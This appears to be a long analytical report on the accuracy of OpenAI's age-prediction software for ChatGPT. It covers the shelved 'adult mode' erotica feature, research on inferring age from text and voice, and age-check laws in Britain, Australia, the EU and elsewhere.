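OpenAI's later support for SB 1119 counts somewhat against the harshest reading of its motives. Companies can face legal liability under that law for failing to act (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*), so OpenAI endorsed a law that exposed it to some legal risk, though only after its own proposal had met strong opposition.

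## How often the prediction is wrong

In March 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's age-prediction software had at one point treated about 12% of minors as adults. With around 100 million people under 18 using ChatGPT every week, that error rate would have left about 12 million of them in the adult version. OpenAI has not published an error rate, so much of what outsiders know about the software's accuracy comes from this figure.

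### What the 12% measures

Other outlets relayed the figure from the Journal's article on the planned adult mode in slightly different words. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* says the software made this error about 12% of the time "at one point". The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* says "at times", which would fit a rate that rose and fell. Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT's planned "adult mode" caused concern within OpenAI* mentions no time. None of them dates the measurement, so it could come from a test before the January rollout or from the live system afterwards.

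All three sources describe 12% as the share of minors the software missed, so its recall, the share it caught, was 88%. The phrase "12% of the time" can't mean that minors owned 12% of the accounts in the adult version. By Altman's count of almost a billion users, 100 million minors would be about 10% of the total, so minors would have owned only about 10% of those accounts even if the software had flagged nobody.

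The meaning of the 12% also depends on which minors OpenAI counted. Teenagers who give their real age at sign-up get the teen protections without any prediction. If the 12% covers all minors, including these, the software missed a larger share of those who gave a false birth date, the group it is supposed to find. For example, if half of the 100 million minors gave their real age, all 12 million missed minors would be among the other 50 million, a miss rate of 24%. If OpenAI measured only the minors who claimed to be adults, the software would miss 12% of those 50 million, or 6 million.

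A single error rate for all minors also doesn't show how errors vary by age. An overall rate of 12% could mean that the system mistakes 20% of 16- and 17-year-olds and 4% of younger users for adults, if the two groups were the same size. That would be less worrying than 12% at every age, because a 17-year-old will soon get the adult version.

The 100 million figure is also uncertain. Neither The Decoder nor Engadget explains where it comes from, and minors who lie about their age are hard to count. If it were the number of accounts the software flagged, it would include some adults and leave out the minors the software missed. For example, suppose the software identified 88% of minors, wrongly flagged 5% of adults, and flagged 100 million accounts out of a billion. Only 53 million of the flagged accounts would belong to minors, and ChatGPT would have about 60 million minors in total.

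OpenAI told the Journal that its software meets industry standards and that no such system will be foolproof. The industry standard is hard to determine. NIST publishes error rates for facial age estimation, but Lueks and colleagues found no clear data on how well inferring age from behavior works. Of the 85 academic publications that Ma and colleagues reviewed, 52 discussed rights and access, but only 25 discussed accuracy, error and fairness.

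### The 10% figure

The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (March 26, 2026) gave a different number, reporting that internal testing had found an error rate of about 10%, "meaning roughly one in ten users could be misclassified".

This may just be the 12% figure, rounded and with "users" in place of "minors". Taken literally, though, it is the share of all users the software misclassifies. That measure is nearly useless here, because software that flagged nobody would do equally well.

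Loose rounding seems more likely than both figures being right, unless the testers used a lower threshold than the live service. An overall error rate of 10% would mean 100 million errors among a billion users. If 12 million of those were missed minors, the other 88 million would be adults wrongly flagged as minors. They would be nearly 10% of all adults and half of all flagged accounts. Putting that many adults in the teen version would probably have caused a much bigger outcry than the complaints on Reddit and X.

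In January, OpenAI promised to keep improving the software's accuracy, and it acknowledges on its help page from late 2026 that age prediction is "not perfect". The software may well miss far fewer than 12% of minors by now, but OpenAI doesn't confirm this on those pages.

### How many people the errors would affect

The Journal's figure covers only missed minors, so the table below uses three possible rates of wrongly flagged adults. It is based on an assumed population of 100 million minors and 900 million adults, in which the software misses 12 million minors and flags the other 88 million.

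| Share of adults wrongly flagged | Wrongly flagged adults | All flagged accounts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 million | 97 million | 91% |
| 5% | 45 million | 133 million | 66% |
| 10% | 90 million | 178 million | 49% |

The rate for adults has such a large effect because there are nine adults for every minor. Wrongly flagging one more percentage point of adults affects another 9 million people, while one more point of recall finds only another 1 million minors. In the last row, the software classifies 88% of minors and 90% of adults correctly, but it still restricts more adults than minors.

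These errors would probably fall mostly on young adults. If 45 million errors all fell on, say, 200 million users aged 18 to 24, more than one in five of them would get the teen version. The error rate could therefore be low for adults overall and still be a serious nuisance for students.

### Moving the threshold

The three rows above describe three different programs, some better than others at recognizing adults. Once a company has trained its program, it can lower one error rate only by moving the threshold, which raises the other.

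To see how steep the trade can be, suppose that the software's scores for adults and for minors form two overlapping bell curves of the same width. Place them so that one threshold misses 12% of minors and flags 5% of adults, as in the middle row above. Moving the threshold then gives these results:

| Share of adults wrongly flagged | Wrongly flagged adults | Missed minors | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
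| 1% | 9 million | 31 million | 88% |
| 2% | 18 million | 22 million | 81% |
| 5% | 45 million | 12 million | 66% |
| 10% | 90 million | 6 million | 51% |
| 20% | 180 million | 2 million | 35% |

As the classifier finds more minors, the number of adults it flags for each additional one rises quickly. Increasing the share of adults flagged from 1% to 2% adds 9 million adults and finds 9 million more minors, or about one adult per minor. Going from 5% to 10% adds about eight adults per additional minor, and going from 10% to 20% adds more than 20. Real scores won't follow such neat curves, but a useful classifier generally behaves this way because it finds the most obvious minors first.

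Where to stop depends on how bad each error is. An adult wrongly placed in the teen version loses access to some content but can usually undo the mistake by verifying their age. A 14-year-old mistaken for an adult gets none of the teen protections, and the mistake may never be found. Someone who thinks one missed minor is as bad as ten wrongly flagged adults would accept the move from 5% to 10% but not the further move to 20%. The balance also depends on what the adult version allows. When the Journal published its article, OpenAI still planned to add erotic conversations to the adult version.

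This is also why the 12% alone is weak evidence about the software's quality. OpenAI could get almost any miss rate by moving the threshold, and software that flagged everyone would miss no minors. Missing 12% of minors would be impressive if the software flagged only 1% of adults, but not if it flagged 20% of them.

### Inferring age from a conversation

Outside researchers can't run OpenAI's model on accounts whose owners' ages they know. Some have instead tested how well other models infer age from language. This is relevant because OpenAI lists the general topics people discuss as one of its signals.

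Zhang and colleagues built a system that judges from a conversation whether the speaker is a minor, and created 8,328 artificial dialogues in Chinese to develop and test it. About half were based on anonymized posts by people seeking emotional help, and the rest on school textbooks, adult courses and professional exams. The speaker's age or stage of life was explicit in the dialogues used for development but never in the 1,665 test dialogues, where the system had to rely on indirect clues such as school schedules, parents' rules, jobs and rent.

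They compared their full system with several alternatives, including the same language model given only a careful prompt, and a content-safety model they retrained for the task. The first two columns of results below come from their test, in which half of the speakers were minors. The last two are calculated from the first two.

| Method | Recall | Precision in the test | Adults wrongly flagged | Precision if 10% are minors |
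|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 90% | 94% | 6% | 62% |
| Direct prompting | 88% | 83% | 18% | 35% |
| Retrained safety model | 53% | 90% | 6% | 49% |

A precision of 94% means that the full system flagged about 14.6 minors for every adult. A service where 10% of users are minors has nine times as many adults per minor as the test did, so the system would flag only 14.6/9, or about 1.6, minors per adult, a precision of 62%. With direct prompting, the ratio would fall from about 4.9 minors per adult to 0.55, so roughly two of every three flagged users would be adults.

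The full system and direct prompting find nearly the same share of minors, and their precision in the test differs by only about 10 points. At a realistic base rate, that difference determines whether most flagged people are minors or adults.

The 62% is probably too pessimistic for ordinary adults, since Zhang and colleagues chose adults who sound like schoolchildren. Real teenagers also sometimes state their age, which would raise recall. But software generated the dialogues, and their clues may be clearer than those in real chats, where people change the subject, paste in other people's text and leave things out. The study didn't include a test on a live platform, so we don't know which effect is larger.

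People find the task difficult too. Fifty non-experts in their twenties read 40 of the test dialogues, most of which the researchers had selected as hard, misleading or borderline. They were right 73% of the time overall and 55% of the time on the five borderline dialogues. On two of the 40, they split 25 to 25. Because these dialogues were harder than average, the 73% can't be compared with the system's results on the full test. But the results suggest that some conversations don't contain enough information for even better software to determine the speaker's age.

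### A teenager who writes like an adult

Clues to a person's age can also be misleading. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) compares three handwritten answers to an extra-credit question on a community-college biology final. The question asked students what happiness is and whether they were happy. The writers were a 17-year-old man, a 28-year-old woman and a 45-year-old man. The 17-year-old's answer is the most formal and hedged of the three, and the 45-year-old's is a casual one about hockey tickets.

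Six language models had to match each answer to one of the three writers. In a separate test, they estimated the writers' ages without seeing any options. Lee counted an estimate as correct if it was within three years of 17 or was a range that included 17.

| Model | Gave the 17-year-old's answer to an adult | Acceptable age estimate for the 17-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 8% | 26% |
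| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50% | 17% |
| Grok 4.5 | 81% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 81% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 90% | 0% |

Four of the six models attributed the teenager's text to an adult at least half the time. Random guessing would make this mistake 67% of the time, so the bottom three models did worse than chance on this text. They mostly attributed it to the 28-year-old, which suggests they associated formal writing with maturity.

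Each model also had to use every label once, so whenever it attributed the teenager's answer to an adult, it had to label an adult's answer as 17. A real service doesn't have this constraint, but the same assumption about style could still lead it to miss a formal teenager and flag a playful 45-year-old as a minor.

The estimates without options are harder to apply to ChatGPT because they were not scored on whether the guess was under 18. A guess of 20 for the teenager counted as acceptable, although it would put him in the adult version. A guess of 13 would put him in the correct version but counted as wrong.

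When Lee told the models that the texts came from a community-college final, Claude Fable 5's accuracy across all three answers fell from 94% to 69%. The setting may have made the model less likely to conclude that one of the writers was 17, although Lee didn't test that explanation. A reminder that people adapt their writing to their audience raised GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy from 63% to 84% but had no detectable effect on the three weakest models.

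Raising the confidence threshold removes errors only if the software's confidence is lower when it is wrong. In Lee's study, Grok 4.5, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro were on average more confident when they were wrong, and only Claude Fable 5 showed even a weak link between higher confidence and correct answers. Zhang and colleagues' system was much better at ranking likely minors above likely adults, so not every system has this problem. But a developer has to check a model's stated confidence against known ages before using that confidence to sort people.

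Lee presents the work as a case study, and three texts can't support more than that. The set is deliberately unusual, with the youngest writer sounding the oldest, so an error rate of 50% or 90% on it is not an estimate for teenagers in general. The study also didn't test human readers, and many teachers might have made the same mistake. It does show that a capable model can repeatedly and confidently misjudge a teenager's age because of how he writes. That matters for a chatbot that students use for formal essays, though less if OpenAI's software considers only what users discuss and not their style.

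### Estimating age from children's voices

Younger children often talk to chatbots instead of typing. In *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*, Stewart, Kraus and colleagues (2026) played recordings of 278 American children, all under 13, to language models that accept audio. They asked the models whether each speaker was over 13, whether the speaker was over 18, and how old the speaker was.

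The models placed a child over 13 in 2.5% to 42.5% of answers, depending on the model and the recordings. Every model that answered also placed some of the children over 18. No regulator has set an acceptable error rate, so the researchers chose a limit of 5% for the question about age 13. Only 3 of 12 combinations of model and recording met it.

The lowest and highest error rates both came from GPT-4o Audio Preview, tested on recordings of the same group of 8- to 11-year-old schoolchildren. It was wrong in 2.5% of its answers when the clips lasted about 30 seconds and in 42.5% when the researchers cut them to 6 seconds. Estimates from written transcripts were less accurate than those from audio. With 30-second transcripts, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o each estimated that the children were over 13 more than half the time. With only 6 seconds of transcript, Gemini's average estimate rose from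 11 years to 16.

These models guessed older ages when they had less information. If OpenAI's software had the same tendency, it would miss more minors among new accounts, which have little history.

A reported error rate also depends on how missing answers are counted. On the 6-second clips, GPT-4o gave a usable answer only about a third of the time, and the 42.5% covers only those answers. A service that assumed a child after every refusal would have misjudged 14.7% of cases, and one that assumed an adult would have misjudged 80.1%.

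The same question applies to the Journal's 12%. Suppose OpenAI's software could not score one in five minors because their accounts had too little history, and it misclassified 12% of the others as adults. The miss rate for all minors would be about 10% if the unscored minors got the teen version and about 30% if they got the adult one. OpenAI has promised a safer default, which would give the lower rate if it applies to accounts with little history.

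Repeated predictions make it more likely that a user will be misjudged at least once. In one set of tests with background noise, Gemini was wrong in 6.1% of its answers about whether a child was over 13. But it answered up to 27 times per child, and 68% of the children got at least one wrong answer. No child got a wrong answer most of the time, so a service that acts on a single result will make more mistakes than one that requires several matching results. OpenAI updates its predictions over time, so the share of adults it flags at some point in a year could be much larger than the share it flags on any one day. The company has not explained how many predictions it takes to move an account.

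Stewart and colleagues found that asking two questions and treating a speaker as over 13 only if both answers agreed cut the error rate below 3% in ten of the 12 combinations. However, every speaker in the study was a child, so any rule that makes it harder to count as older would do well, and the study couldn't show how often adults would be wrongly classed as younger.

Some of the errors had nothing to do with the models' ability. A faulty software library had scrambled the recordings sent to Gemini, which returned confident estimates averaging 37 years for children whose average age was 7. Nothing in the output indicated a problem, and the researchers spent months looking for the cause. Later, OpenAI retired GPT-4o Audio Preview, and the replacement refused nearly every question about age. Error rates can change when any part of a system changes, so a 12% rate from "one point" in or before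 March 2026 is poor evidence about the software OpenAI runs in December.

### Why the results don't transfer to ChatGPT

None of the three studies tested OpenAI's age-prediction model. Zhang and colleagues' system analyzed one conversation at a time, Lee's models analyzed a paragraph by each writer, and Stewart and colleagues' analyzed at most about half a minute of speech. OpenAI's model can use months of account activity. A 17-year-old who writes like a 40-year-old may still stop using ChatGPT during class and ask about high school chemistry every week, so account history should correct some of the mistakes that come from analyzing language alone.

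The languages and ages differ too. Chinese dialogues about Chinese exams may be easier or harder to classify than English chats, and telling an 8-year-old from an adult is a different task from telling a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old. Zhang and colleagues' 90% recall is close to the 88% implied by the Journal's report, but this is a coincidence because the two figures are based on different people, evidence and thresholds. The studies are most relevant to new accounts.

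Testers can pose as teenagers on accounts registered to adults and see whether the software reacts to obvious clues, but they can't easily imitate a year of a real teenager's habits. They would also need many accounts to measure how often the software is wrong. For example, estimating a miss rate of 12% to within one percentage point takes a random sample of about 4,000 minors whose ages are known.

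OpenAI could measure the error rates fairly easily. For teenagers, it could use accounts linked to a parent's, hide the stated ages from the software, and count how many it still flagged as under 18. These teenagers may behave differently from those who lie about their age, so the result would be approximate. For adults, OpenAI could invite a random sample to verify their ages with Persona. With both rates, broken down by age, anyone could work out how many minors the system misses and how many adults it restricts.

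## The planned adult mode, October 2025 to its suspension in March 2026

OpenAI wanted age prediction partly so that it could relax ChatGPT's rules for adults. The most disputed change it planned was "adult mode", an option for sexual text conversations. Altman promised it for December 2025, but OpenAI delayed it twice and put it on hold indefinitely in March 2026. Errors in age prediction contributed to that decision but were probably not the main reason.

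### From the first promise to the suspension

OpenAI had considered allowing sexual content long before it announced age prediction. In May 2024, it wrote in a document on model behavior that it was exploring whether it could responsibly allow such content "in age-appropriate contexts". Joanne Jang, who helped write the document, told NPR that OpenAI wanted people to discuss whether a complete ban on erotic text and nude images was necessary (Michigan Public, 2024). She ruled out deepfakes. In February 2025, OpenAI relaxed its Model Spec to permit written erotica in appropriate contexts. *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’* (Nolan, 2025) presents this change as a quieter forerunner of adult mode.

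Altman sounded less keen in a podcast that August. He said he was proud that OpenAI had resisted temptations such as adding a "sex bot avatar" to ChatGPT. Such features could increase growth or revenue, he said, but would conflict with the company's long-term goal. *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) contrasts this with his post on X two months later.

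In that October 14 post, Altman promised erotica for verified adults in December. He said OpenAI could safely relax most of ChatGPT's restrictions because it had reduced the chatbot's mental health risks and had new tools, according to The Standard's *OpenAI to allow mature content on ChatGPT for adult verified users*. He had not warned his staff. OpenAI had introduced a council of outside experts to advise it on well-being only hours earlier, and the timing frustrated people inside the company, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by The Decoder.

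In December, Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, said she expected adult mode in the first quarter of 2026, according to a news report on LexisNexis. OpenAI was still testing age prediction in some countries and did not begin the wider rollout until January 20. It also had another reason to wait, because in December Altman sent staff a "code red" memo telling them to concentrate on ChatGPT's core features through the same quarter, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI Pushes Back ‘Adult Mode’ Rollout*.

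OpenAI delayed adult mode a second time in early March. It said it wanted to focus on "work that is a higher priority for more users right now", including improvements to ChatGPT's intelligence and personality, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is reportedly pushing back the launch of its 'adult mode'*. It still intended to release the feature. Later that month, the Journal reported that the company hoped to launch it in about a month, according to Tangermann's *Details Emerge About OpenAI's "Adult Mode"*.

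On March 26, 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned adult mode indefinitely, according to the Reuters article *OpenAI indefinitely pauses plans to release erotic chatbot, FT says* (Sriram, 2026). OpenAI told the newspaper that it would first conduct long-term research into the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachments. When the news agency AFP asked for more, a spokesperson had "nothing further to add" (*OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot*, 2026).

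In September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), a column in a Brazilian newspaper, still described a project with no launch date. No reports of a revival had appeared by early December 2026.

### What OpenAI planned and who could have used it

Adult mode would have been limited to text at launch, with no erotic images, voice or video. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the chats would be "smut rather than pornography". She also said ChatGPT would encourage users to seek relationships in the real world.

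Limiting adult mode to text would have kept it from producing sexual images of real people, which Grok had been posting by the million. It would have done much less to prevent emotional dependence, since Adam Raine and the others whose families sued OpenAI allegedly became attached to ChatGPT through conversation.

Reports differ on how OpenAI would have kept minors out. The Next Web says the company relied on age prediction rather than identity checks. Business Today (2026) says adult mode would probably have required users to verify that they were over 18. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*, ChatGPT's app code also pointed to verification, listing the project under its internal name, "Citron Mode", with a planned age check for users 18 and older.

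OpenAI's own explanation doesn't make clear whether every adult who wanted erotica would have to prove their age, or only those whom the software had doubts about. The company repeated to Nolan in October that doubtful cases would get the under-18 version, and said adults could prove their age "to unlock adult capabilities". Altman's phrase "verified adults" and the app code make it more likely that every adult would need to do so. But OpenAI sometimes uses "verification" loosely, as Lehane did in Davos when he applied it to age prediction.

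The two designs would have let in very different numbers of minors. If 100,000 17-year-olds whom the software had mistaken for adults tried to use adult mode, all of them would get in if access depended on prediction alone. If they also had to pass a selfie check with the accuracy assumed earlier for Persona, about 33,000 would get in with a minimum estimated age of 18, and about 4,000 with a minimum of 21. The higher minimum would also send most 19-year-olds to a document check.

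The Journal found that the software had at one point missed about 12% of minors, and Engadget concluded that millions of minors could have reached erotic chats. That follows if age prediction was the only barrier. If OpenAI planned to verify everyone who wanted adult mode, the missed minors would still have faced an age check, and the share who passed it would matter more than the 12%.

Universal verification would also have had weaknesses. A child who borrowed a parent's verified account could have used adult mode unnoticed, because age prediction stops after verification. Adults would have lost some privacy, since anyone who wanted a sexual conversation would have had to show Persona their face or an identity document, and some would have refused.

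### Why adult mode would have made missed minors more costly

The harm from mistaking a minor for an adult depends on how much the rules for adults and teenagers differ. A 15-year-old misclassified today gets looser limits on violence and role play. With adult mode and no further check, the same mistake would also have given them access to erotica.

A service can flag more accounts if missing a minor becomes more harmful. Suppose OpenAI considered one missed minor as bad as 10 wrongly flagged adults. It should then flag any account with more than a 1 in 11 chance of belonging to a minor. At 1 in 11, the risks are equal, because a 1/11 chance of missing a minor, multiplied by 10, equals the 10/11 chance of wrongly flagging an adult. If adding erotica made a missed minor as bad as 30 wrongly flagged adults, the threshold would fall to 1 in 31.

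The cost to adults can be estimated with the bell curves used earlier to show the effect of moving the threshold, again assuming 100 million minors and 900 million adults:

| One missed minor counts as much as | Flag accounts above | Missed minors | Wrongly flagged adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 wrongly flagged adults | 9% | 7 million | 76 million |
| 30 wrongly flagged adults | 3% | 3 million | 147 million |

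The lower threshold would protect about 4 million more minors but put about 70 million more adults in the teen version. Many of these adults would have no interest in erotica, and they would lose freedom because of a feature meant to expand it for adults. New accounts would be a particular problem because, in the invented example from the account of the January rollout, a new user who stated an adult age still had about a 3% chance of being a minor, which is right at the new threshold.

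Adults wrongly flagged as minors would also lose more if the adult version offered more, which is a reason to raise the threshold again. The balance between the two effects depends on how much weight OpenAI gives to adults' access to erotica compared with protecting minors from it.

A separate check for adult mode would avoid most of this trade-off. OpenAI could keep its existing threshold for the teen protections and ask for proof of age only from people who wanted sexual content. Adults who didn't want it would notice no change. This is probably the best argument for the verification that OpenAI apparently planned, based on the app code.

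### The case for adult mode

Altman mainly argued that adults should be free to decide for themselves. In his October post, he said that the restrictions OpenAI had introduced out of concern for mental health had made ChatGPT less useful and enjoyable for many people without mental health problems. After the criticism, he said that erotica was only one example of the greater freedom he wanted to give adults, and that ChatGPT would still treat users in a mental health crisis differently.

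Adults could also get similar content elsewhere. Nolan points out that xAI had already given Grok a "companion mode" with a highly sexualized anime character called Ani, while Character.ai and Replika served people looking for AI companions. Refusing such content in ChatGPT therefore protects adults only if they don't switch to a competitor, though they also lose less from the refusal because they can switch.

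Several surveys suggested strong demand, but they measured different things:

- Harvard Business Review surveyed 6,000 regular AI users in April 2025 and found that "companionship and therapy" was the most common use. That category includes a great deal that isn't sexual.
- Vantage Point Counseling Services surveyed 1,012 US adults that September, and nearly one in three said they had had an intimate or romantic relationship with a chatbot.
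- Ark Invest estimated that adult-focused AI platforms had captured 14.5% of a market that OnlyFans used to dominate, up from 1.5% a year earlier.

Ark Invest's figure is the closest thing to evidence that people would pay for erotica, but it is little help in estimating how many of them would choose ChatGPT.

OpenAI had commercial reasons to offer an adult mode. According to the Journal, Altman suggested that erotic content would increase growth and revenue, though in August he had been proud of resisting that temptation. Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026) adds that he announced the feature amid reports that people were spending less time on ChatGPT. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thought OpenAI was also sending a message to users who were angry about losing GPT-4o, an older model some of them had become attached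 to.

Fortune (2025) noted that early providers of sexual AI content had run into legal trouble and harmful abuse. OpenAI had much more to lose than most of them because schools, businesses and families already used its product.

### Objections about minors

When OpenAI briefed its well-being council on adult mode in January, the members warned that minors would inevitably find ways around the protections. Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (2026) quotes the Journal's sources as saying the members were "unanimous—and furious".

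OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) lists six specialists in child development, psychology, and the effects of technology on mental health, although Engadget counted eight members. The council could only advise, since OpenAI had stated from the start that it remained responsible for its own decisions. By the January meeting, OpenAI had already told the members that it planned to go ahead with adult mode despite their concerns.

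Mark Cuban, the investor and television personality, made a more commercial argument. In a reply to Altman that Fortune (2025) reproduced, he wrote that "no parent is going to trust" the age gate and that parents would push their children toward other companies' chatbots. This objection is harder to answer with better software, because even if OpenAI cut its error rate to 1%, parents couldn't easily verify it, and those who doubted it could still keep their children off ChatGPT.

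Some employees and investors also worried that minors would see explicit material. Their objection is very strong if the gate relies on age prediction alone, and weaker but still reasonable if it asks everyone for an identity document.

### Objections about adults

The council also warned that AI-generated erotica could make users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT. One member, referring to people who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with the chatbot, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". This concern applies to adults as well as teenagers, so even a perfect age check would not resolve it. All but one of the people in the seven lawsuits of November 2025 were adults.

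According to the Journal, OpenAI employees feared that adult mode could lead to compulsive use, a drift toward more extreme content, and the loss of real friendships and romantic relationships. A former senior employee told the Financial Times that "AI shouldn't replace your friends or your family" and that the issue contributed to their decision to leave. Others questioned whether an erotic chatbot fitted OpenAI's stated mission of benefiting humanity.

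Altman had claimed in October that OpenAI had dealt with the serious mental health issues. 404 Media was skeptical, pointing to the distress some users expressed in August 2025 when OpenAI replaced older models with GPT-5. These reactions show that some adults had become strongly attached to a chatbot without an erotic mode, but not whether erotica would have made such attachments more common or more harmful. OpenAI now says it wants to research roughly that question.

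The strongest reply is that adults are allowed to do many things that may be bad for them, including reading erotica. But a novel, like the films in Altman's comparison, doesn't respond to its audience, so research on books would be very weak evidence about a chatbot's effects. Without better evidence, it would be reasonable for a cautious company to wait, or for one that puts adult freedom first to offer the feature with limits on use by people in distress.

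OpenAI also had trouble controlling the sexual content its models produced, a problem that identifying adult users accurately would not have solved. It had trained the models to avoid sexual material, and its engineers found it harder than expected to make them produce it reliably. When they used training data with sexual content, the models also generated scenes involving bestiality and incest that were difficult to filter out. OpenAI was still struggling to allow erotica while blocking non-consensual scenarios and sexual content about children.

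### Did age prediction's errors cause the suspension?

The errors probably mattered most for the first delay. OpenAI had not rolled out age prediction in December, so launching adult mode on time would have meant verifying everyone's age or relying on self-declared age. The "code red" memo may also have delayed the work. Age prediction was running after January 20, so the later delays need a further explanation.

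Some evidence suggests that poor accuracy contributed to the suspension. heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode*, summarizing the Financial Times, says that adult mode depended on working age verification, which OpenAI did not yet have. It puts the error rate at over 10%, consistent with the Journal's 12%. But it says the decisive reasons were reportedly investors' criticism and resistance within the company.

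The timing also makes it less likely that the errors were the main cause. When the Journal published its figure, OpenAI still hoped to launch in about a month. Nothing in the reports suggests that accuracy got worse before March 26. The bad publicity may have increased the pressure, but the company already knew how often its software missed minors.

In the same week, OpenAI also shut down its video app Sora and scaled back shopping inside ChatGPT, which suggests a broader change of strategy. Gus Hurwitz of the University of Pennsylvania's law school told Axios that he would see the suspension first as "simply a pure business decision". OpenAI was preparing for a possible stock market listing, and he thought it would not want to worry investors with legal or political uncertainty. Ji put more weight on growing public pressure over child safety and mental health.

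Investors questioned why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside", according to The Next Web. Age prediction's errors increased that risk. OpenAI had also just listed the lawsuits over users' deaths among the top risks to its business in a document for investors, so a report of a 14-year-old using adult mode would have been damaging even if such cases were rare.

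OpenAI might well have suspended adult mode even if age prediction had made no mistakes, because the concerns about dependence, the trouble with illegal content and the small expected profit would have remained. If the errors had been the only problem, OpenAI could have required every user of adult mode to verify their age with Persona, which was already checking ages for ChatGPT. That would have discouraged some customers and reduced the expected profit further, so the errors could have influenced investors indirectly.

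OpenAI's stated reason supports the same conclusion. OpenAI promised research on explicit chats and emotional attachment, and better age prediction would not replace that research. The company has not said what results would persuade it to release adult mode, or when it expects to have them.

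## Age-check laws and other companies' systems, 2025 and 2026

OpenAI launched age prediction while lawmakers in several countries were still deciding what to require of chatbots. Few of the resulting laws mention inferring age from behavior. Most require a result, such as keeping pornography away from children, and leave regulators to judge whether a company's method is good enough. The last column of this table is therefore partly a matter of judgment.

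| Law | What it asks about age | Does it reach general chatbots? | Is inference from behavior enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Online Safety Act | "Highly effective" checks for pornography, proportionate steps elsewhere | Partly, for example if they search the web | Doubtful for pornography, possible elsewhere |
| Australia's age-restricted material codes | Keep under-18s from pornography, self-harm content and similar material | Yes | Possibly |
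| Australia's under-16 rule | "Reasonable steps" to keep under-16s off social media | No | Yes, as one of several methods |
| EU Digital Services Act | Assess and reduce risks to minors | ChatGPT must comply by January 2027 | Possibly |
| Brazil's Digital ECA | Reliable checks for content unsuitable for minors | Yes, if minors are likely to use them | Unsettled |
| California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243 | No check, but duties toward users known to be minors | Probably | The law doesn't ask for it |
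| California's device-signal law, AB 1043, from 2027 | Devices and app stores send apps an age range | Yes, as apps | Only strong evidence can override the signal |
| Texas app-store law, blocked by a judge in December 2025 | Stores verify ages and get parents' consent | Yes, as apps | No |
| GUARD Act, a US bill | Chatbot companies verify every user | Yes | Probably not |

### Britain and Australia

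The UK Online Safety Act is strictest about pornography, and a tick box does not count as an age check. Lueks and colleagues list methods that the regulator, Ofcom, accepts, including digital ID, credit cards, facial age estimation and checks through a phone network. Inference from someone's chats isn't among them, but Ofcom's list is open-ended, and its guidance also accepts estimates based on where else a person has used their email address. A company could argue that its own inference should count too, but it would have to show that the method is accurate, robust, reliable and fair, which would be hard if the method missed 12% of minors.

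Whether the Act covers a chatbot depends on what the chatbot does. Ofcom explained in November 2024 that the Act covers AI tools that search several websites, and services on which people share chatbots they have made. ChatGPT searches the web, so its search function probably counts as a search service, whose provider must assess risks to children and take proportionate steps. A chatbot that only talks to one person at a time could fall outside most of the Act. In February 2026, after the Grok images, the government announced that it would extend the Act's duties on illegal content, which don't depend on a user's age, to all chatbots.

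A British code on children's data is closer to what OpenAI does. According to Lueks and colleagues, services that children are likely to use should either treat everyone as a child or reliably distinguish children from adults under the code. But it covers data handling and feature design much more than a chatbot's answers.

Australia has the most direct rule for chatbots. Since March 9, 2026, its industry codes have required AI services, including general chatbots, to keep under-18s from pornography, extreme violence and material that encourages self-harm or eating disorders. The penalty for a breach can reach A$49.5 million. The requirements depend on the risk, so a service that reliably refuses to produce such material has less need to check users' ages. The code for search engines lists using AI to estimate age from relevant data as an example of acceptable age assurance. This closely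 resembles age prediction, but the measure must still be appropriate to the risk.

Australia's better-known rule, in force since December 10, 2025, requires social media companies to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from having accounts. It applies to services that have connecting users with each other as a significant purpose, so it doesn't cover ChatGPT. The online safety regulator, eSafety, accepts age inference as part of a layered approach, and platforms may not make government ID the only way to prove age. The rule still matters to OpenAI because it has pushed the largest platforms to build similar software.

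### ChatGPT as a search engine in EU law

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms accessible to minors to protect their privacy and safety. The law defines an online platform as a service that stores what its users post and spreads it to the public. A chatbot that answers one person privately doesn't easily fit that definition.

On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, putting it under the same regime as Google Search. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI had reported around 159 million, according to Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine*. In May, OpenAI had asked European lawmakers to keep "a clear legal distinction" between AI tools and other digital services.

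OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*. It must then assess each year the risks ChatGPT poses to minors and to users' mental well-being. Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026) adds that the company must submit to independent audits and share data with regulators and vetted researchers. These requirements may be outsiders' best chance of learning how often age prediction is wrong, because an auditor could hardly judge how well OpenAI protects minors without that figure.

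The DSA doesn't require OpenAI to check ages. It lists age assurance as one way the largest services can reduce risks, and it doesn't require platforms to process extra personal data just to find out who is a minor. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on minors are written for online platforms, but they are the obvious standard for ChatGPT too. They recommend age verification for the riskiest services, such as pornography and gambling, and allow age estimation where the risk is lower.

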